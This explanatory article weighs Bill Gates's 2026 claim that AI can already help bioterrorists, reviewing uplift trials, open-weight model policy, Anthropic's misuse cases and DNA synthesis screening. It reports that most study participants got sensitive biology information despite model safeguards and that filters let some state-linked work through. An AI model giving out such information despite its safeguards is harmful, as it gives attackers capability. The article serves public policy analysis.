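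None of this would bind developers abroad. Gates therefore wants the United States to work with other countries, including China, on AI's biological and cyber risks, and he asked for progress by the time President Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027. In August he had proposed an international body modelled partly on nuclear inspections and aviation rules. The nuclear comparison is loose, because inspectors can count fuel and visit reactors, but anyone can copy a model's files in secret. Rules on the large data centres that train and run the biggest models would be easier to check.

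Gates wrote in the August essay that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, but did not think such a slowdown would happen. His narrower requests also face considerable political obstacles. According to 凤凰网, Trump has dismissed work on AI guidelines for the G20 as a globalist plot and prefers to let the industry regulate itself.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Klein presented Gates with the administration's argument that product liability and companies' own interests are enough to keep AI safe. Klein attributed this view to Trump, his adviser David Sacks and, to a degree, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. Gates replied that drugs, aircraft and cars are all subject to safety rules, not just lawsuits. He said leaving AI to the industry was "just insane".

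He has the stronger argument in that exchange when it comes to biological attacks. Liability works when courts can trace a harm to a product and the maker can pay for it. After a man-made pandemic, investigators might never learn which AI model the attackers had used, and no company could compensate for millions of deaths.

The objections to restricting open-weight models in particular are harder to answer. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. Independent researchers can study the model's files directly, including for safety flaws the developer missed. Countries and small firms can use one without depending on a few large American companies. Gates's assurance that models would stay free and customisable answers the objection about cost and part of the one about dependence. It does not help the hospital, which would have to send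 its data to someone else's platform. It also does not address the worry that a government able to inspect usage records could read its critics' questions.

A ban also comes too late for any model already in circulation, and it does not stop a foreign developer from publishing a new one. Gates's answer to the second problem is the agreement with China, so his plan for open models depends on that diplomacy succeeding. Despite these serious limits, keeping the next generation of models off the open internet would still deny attackers something if each generation is more capable than the last. Whether that benefit outweighs the drawbacks of a ban depends on how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker can do, and Gates has given the least evidence on that point.

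Gates's own complaint about Anthropic shows another drawback of his plan. He told Klein that the company had set the filters on Mythos and Fable, its most capable models, too high, so that people who ask about cancer end up with one of its smaller models. The complaint is reasonable, since questions about treating disease and causing it draw on much of the same biology. Today a cancer researcher blocked by a filter can try an open-weight model instead. If every powerful model had to run behind mandatory safeguards, researchers would find it much harder to get around an overcautious filter, and regulators would have to worry about wrongly blocked questions as well as dangerous answers.

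### His ties to the industry

Gates is not neutral on AI. He has worked with OpenAI since 2016, and by July 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune. He left Microsoft's board in 2020. In an interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted, he conceded that his wealth and his years as an aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger. A US court found in 2000 that, under his leadership, Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly. He told Axios that his past relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which he called a "huge mistake", could also affect how much weight people give his views on AI.

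In his defence, Gates says he knows the industry but no longer has a company's profits to protect. Weise reports in *Bill Gates warns AI Is more dangerous than big tech will admit* that he has also accused the industry of knowingly playing down the dangers because too much money is at stake, although he avoided criticising Microsoft or any other company by name.

The conflict of interest is most obvious in the monitored-platform proposal. Microsoft runs one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses, and a rule requiring powerful open models to run in approved data centres would probably bring it customers. The rule would also weaken free competitors to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and Gates's letter endorsed recent safety proposals from the leaders of both companies. But he also wants those companies to submit to regulators and has suggested taxing the use of AI, neither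 of which would suit them. Congress has good reason to ask who would run the platforms and on what terms, but the commercial benefit doesn't affect whether a terrorist could misuse an open model.

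## How have security experts received his warnings, and does the evidence support them?

Selk reported that nobody on Gates's panel in Munich argued with him. Erna Solberg, then prime minister of Norway, recalled the Black Death, which she said had killed more than half of her country's people. Peter Salama, who ran the World Health Organization's emergencies programme, said such events were inevitable. Both remarks support Gates's case for preparing, but neither is about his claim that non-state groups could now mount an attack.

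An editorial in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2017) told world leaders to listen to Gates, but the history it gave hardly supports putting terrorists first. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the United States spent billions of dollars on drugs, vaccines and warning systems against bioterrorism. The outbreaks that followed, including SARS, swine flu and Ebola, were all natural. The newspaper concluded that nobody can afford to stockpile a remedy for every possible threat. That is a good argument for the faster vaccine development Gates wants, whatever one thinks of bioterrorism.

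### "Ignore Bill Gates"

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, published the fullest reply to Gates in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2017. She accepted that terrorists might "at a stretch" create a viable pathogen, but argued that this is not the same as a sophisticated weapon, and certainly not one that could kill 30 million people.

She also argued that terrorists tend to be conservative in their choice of weapons, preferring those that are easy to get and have worked before, and that few have even considered biological agents. She took the very small number of recorded attacks as a sign that such agents are hard to use, and thought even the most basic attack required more skill than people assume. She expected these barriers to last into the medium term.

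Lentzos wanted attention on national militaries and state-sponsored groups, because they have the money, scientists and organisation that terrorists lack. In her view, a strong international norm against biological weapons and doubt about their usefulness in war have restrained these groups and militaries, but she feared that both restraints were weakening. New techniques might make the weapons more precise and harder to trace, which might appeal to a government fighting a covert or undeclared conflict. A state with weaker conventional forces might see biological weapons as a way to compensate.

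She therefore proposed diplomatic remedies, asking governments to modernise the Biological Weapons Convention, respond together to any breach, improve how they investigate suspected attacks, and open their biodefence programmes to outside scrutiny so that nobody mistakes them for weapons programmes.

Lentzos was answering the headline version of Gates's claim, but her distinction between a pathogen and a weapon still applies to what he actually said. It is most persuasive for a disease like anthrax, which does not pass from person to person, and less so for smallpox, which would keep spreading after a crude release. Her programme and Gates's do not conflict much, because a state's attack would require the same surveillance and vaccines as a terrorist's. However, Gates's Munich proposals did nothing to strengthen the treaty that restrains states.

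Some specialists share Gates's view of the scale of the threat. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, has written that even fairly mild pandemic viruses can kill more people than any nuclear device. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023), which quotes him, cautions that designing a virus on a screen is different from making it in a laboratory and releasing it successfully. That caution applies equally to Gates's line about the computer screen, though neither it nor Esvelt's remark was a reply to Gates.

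### Information or practical skill?

The underlying question in this dispute is what has been stopping terrorists. Published research, the internet and AI all bring an attack closer if terrorists lack information, but better information helps them much less if they lack practical laboratory skill, which people gain by doing and written instructions do not fully convey.

Past attacks mostly suggest that the obstacle is skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale. Its attempts to use biological agents in the early 1990s caused no known deaths, and it turned to nerve gas, killing more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult shows that some terrorists do want biological weapons, but also that even a well-funded group can fail to carry out a deadly attack with them. An earlier attack took less skill and did less harm.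 In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult contaminated food in ten Oregon restaurants, making about 750 people ill but killing none. *How to solve AI biosecurity* includes this case in its review of rogue actors.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A later scientific review found the laboratory evidence less conclusive than the FBI had suggested. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skill, the materials and permission to handle them. That would be a reason to vet staff and secure laboratories, and it would support Lentzos's concern about biodefence programmes.

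Days after her essay appeared, news broke that Canadian virologists had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, using DNA they had ordered from a company. The work cost roughly $100,000. Gates had said in April that advances in biology made it far easier to recreate smallpox, and the experiment supported that narrow claim. But the team had long experience with this family of viruses, so their success showed little about what an untrained group could do. For policy, the experiment most clearly supported screening DNA synthesis orders.

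### Tests of AI on a computer

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other sources such as the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that early studies found little uplift. OpenAI tested 100 people with its GPT-4 model and found at most a mild gain, too small to distinguish from chance. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans people wrote with and without AI.

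Results on knowledge tests changed quickly after that. The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, covers troubleshooting in specialised laboratory work. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, got 43.8% of the questions right, against 22.1% for virologists answering in their own fields. Both scores look low partly because candidates had to identify every correct statement in a list to earn the mark.

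In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether an untrained person can use that knowledge. The study had 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems, all of which could be done at a computer. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and worked in just one of those conditions. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

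Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using them to full effect. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The sample was small and everyone knew who had AI, but those weaknesses are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

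AI systems can also carry out some of the work themselves. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology and software, leading models match or exceed human experts. In one experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. This matters to the dispute about skill because a robot can do some of the manual work a novice would otherwise have to learn. A terrorist would still need access to the robot, and assembling DNA is far from producing a weapon.

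### The laboratory trial

The largest test of practical skill so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts to attempt five tasks that stand in for stages of making a virus, without an instructor or written protocols. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

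The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| Completed the three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% | 6.6% |

That is four people with AI and five without. AI users did somewhat better at several individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. AI users also got further through the procedures before failing. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical one, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes the possibility that AI was a hindrance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

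More than nine in ten people in each group failed to complete the core tasks even though they had the equipment, which is good evidence for Lentzos's view of practical skill. But more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which is some evidence for her critics' side. Specialists had expected this task to be difficult for beginners because it depends on technique that people usually learn from a mentor.

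So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial was also easier than a real plot in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But participants could study only during sessions and could not ask anyone for help.

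The AI users had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available partway through. Zhang and colleagues used models of roughly the same generation, so differences in the tasks probably explain more than differences in the software why the gain was fourfold at the computer but small and uncertain in the laboratory. But Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures directly, because the studies measured different things.

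### How far have later models moved on?

Those models are now well out of date. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4 well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but the company says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. Anthropic is expressing uncertainty, not reporting that the models are dangerous, but this still means the 2025 trial's results can't be assumed to apply to AI in late 2026.

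According to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, specialists have exaggerated how much of a barrier practical skill is. Its evidence includes a demonstration that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus. This challenges Lentzos more seriously than any knowledge test does, but it doesn't prove that a novice could follow the guidance.

Other recent results are less impressive. *TwinLab-Bench*, published in November 2026, tests whether AI can design its own experiments in simulated copies of real laboratories. The best model averaged below 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental mistake was to accept an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. A group trying to create a new disease would need to run such tests, though one following a published method might not.

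Trials with experienced users would be especially valuable, because Aum Shinrikyo's scientists and the suspected anthrax attacker were not novices. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a co-author of the Massachusetts trial, recommends running new trials every six months and piloting studies of experts now. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside the trials.

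### Anthropic's five cases

The same Anthropic report, from September 2026, also includes evidence from actual use in five cases, three involving viruses and two involving toxins. Gates later cited these cases in his letter to Congress.

Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. Four of the five cases involved research with state support or links to a state institution, and one of those projects was planned for a military institute. Much of the work could equally have served medicine. The help ranged from mainly clerical assistance by older models to a complete grant application that Claude Opus 5 drafted in about an hour. Anthropic banned the accounts, but one operator returned within days.

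Anthropic concluded from the cases that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" are using its models, but said the cases are not evidence that a biological threat is imminent. A separate review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These findings fit Lentzos's argument about states better than Gates's about terrorists. They also expose a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. Its filters, built mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, largely let the work through in three of the cases.

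Some coverage omitted these qualifications, much as headlines in 2017 had omitted half of Gates's sentence. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, goes beyond the company's findings, although the article quotes Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced."

### What experts were saying in 2026

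Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, responded to Gates by name in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026), a Fortune column from October. He agreed that AI had crossed a threshold, but wrote that the one Gates described concerns design, and that the next one that matters is whether AI can carry a design into the physical world. He wrote that an attacker still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that AI "has not yet dissolved those barriers".

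Panjabi proposes agreeing in advance on triggers for AI and the response to each, an idea that comes from his time in government. In 2023 a father and daughter in Cambodia caught H5N1 bird flu, and the daughter died. His team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would trigger emergency action, so he could advise against alarming the president. One trigger for AI would be evidence that somebody without advanced training had used it to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert. Another would be proof that AI had greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, but the published trials do not provide that proof.

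The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina addressed the same question in a September column, Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), though she was responding to warnings from AI researchers and executives rather than from Gates. She wrote that AI lowers barriers to knowledge, but that physical work with pathogens will remain necessary for the foreseeable future, and that viruses are typically either very lethal or very contagious, not both. That is a fair reason to doubt the more extreme scenarios, but smallpox, Gates's favourite example, was both. She also went beyond the evidence in presenting Anthropic's cases as people trying to do harm.

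Pannu (2025), a scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* that AI might play a growing part in serious biological risks "in the coming years". She was particularly concerned about specialised models trained on biological data, which get less scrutiny than chatbots and could make the worst possible harm more severe. This matters for Gates's argument about open models because, in one survey of such tools that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were already fully open.

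Security professionals lean towards concern. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. That figure combines present and near-future risk, so it doesn't show how many agree with Gates that the danger has already arrived. However, MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), the Japanese version of an article by Jessica Hamzelou, notes that quite a few scientists think present controls are enough.

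### Agreement on screening DNA orders

People who disagree about AI have jointly backed mandatory screening and recordkeeping for DNA and RNA synthesis. On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, former security officials and DNA manufacturers in an open letter to US legislators, published in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Esvelt signed it, as did Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about claims for AI. Gates is not listed as a signatory.

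The signatories called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed", but saw a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode. They asked Congress to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory, and to require sellers to keep records that investigators could use later. Makers of machines that produce DNA would also have duties. Many large companies have screened voluntarily for years, and the signatories stressed that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

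Screening DNA orders is attractive because it acts at the point where a design becomes physical material, so it can stop someone whether the design came from a chatbot or a library. Wormuth, the former US Army secretary who now heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, signed because she considers screening practical and effective. It would do less against a government that can make its own DNA, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI-assisted design is straining current screening methods.

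The United States still has no binding rule that covers every private supplier, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Existing rules mainly cover federally funded research. The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress* describes two bills. One, which a House committee approved in April 2025, promotes voluntary standards. The other, in the Senate, would require binding regulations, but Panjabi wrote in October that a bipartisan Senate screening bill had not moved since January. California has been considering its own law. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, one of the letter's signatories argues that customers could easily avoid a patchwork of state rules, and that without audits and penalties even a federal rule would be no better than voluntary advice.

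### Can AI already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions?

If by "help" Gates means that AI can give a would-be attacker expert-level answers and speed up work at a computer, the studies support him, including those of 2025 models. None of this evidence supports the stronger reading, that AI has put an attack on that scale within a small group's reach. Chan and colleagues know of no published case in which anyone has used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown in a laboratory that it works. The AI-designed viruses that researchers have built infect bacteria.

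The uplift studies also don't measure deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* comes closest to linking the two. Its forecasters judged that if a future version of the Massachusetts trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. The trial's best estimate was a 1.4-fold uplift, and the top of its range was about 2.5. A doubling would be alarming, but the forecast covers outbreaks of any size, and few of those would kill hundreds of millions of people.

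The word "already" is also hard to justify. The AI executives who signed the June letter had access to their companies' unreleased models and some commercial reason to advertise the models' power, yet they wrote that barriers may fall in the future. Gates could still be right about the newest systems, since no published laboratory trial has tested them, but on the public evidence his claim is a forecast, though he states it as a present fact.
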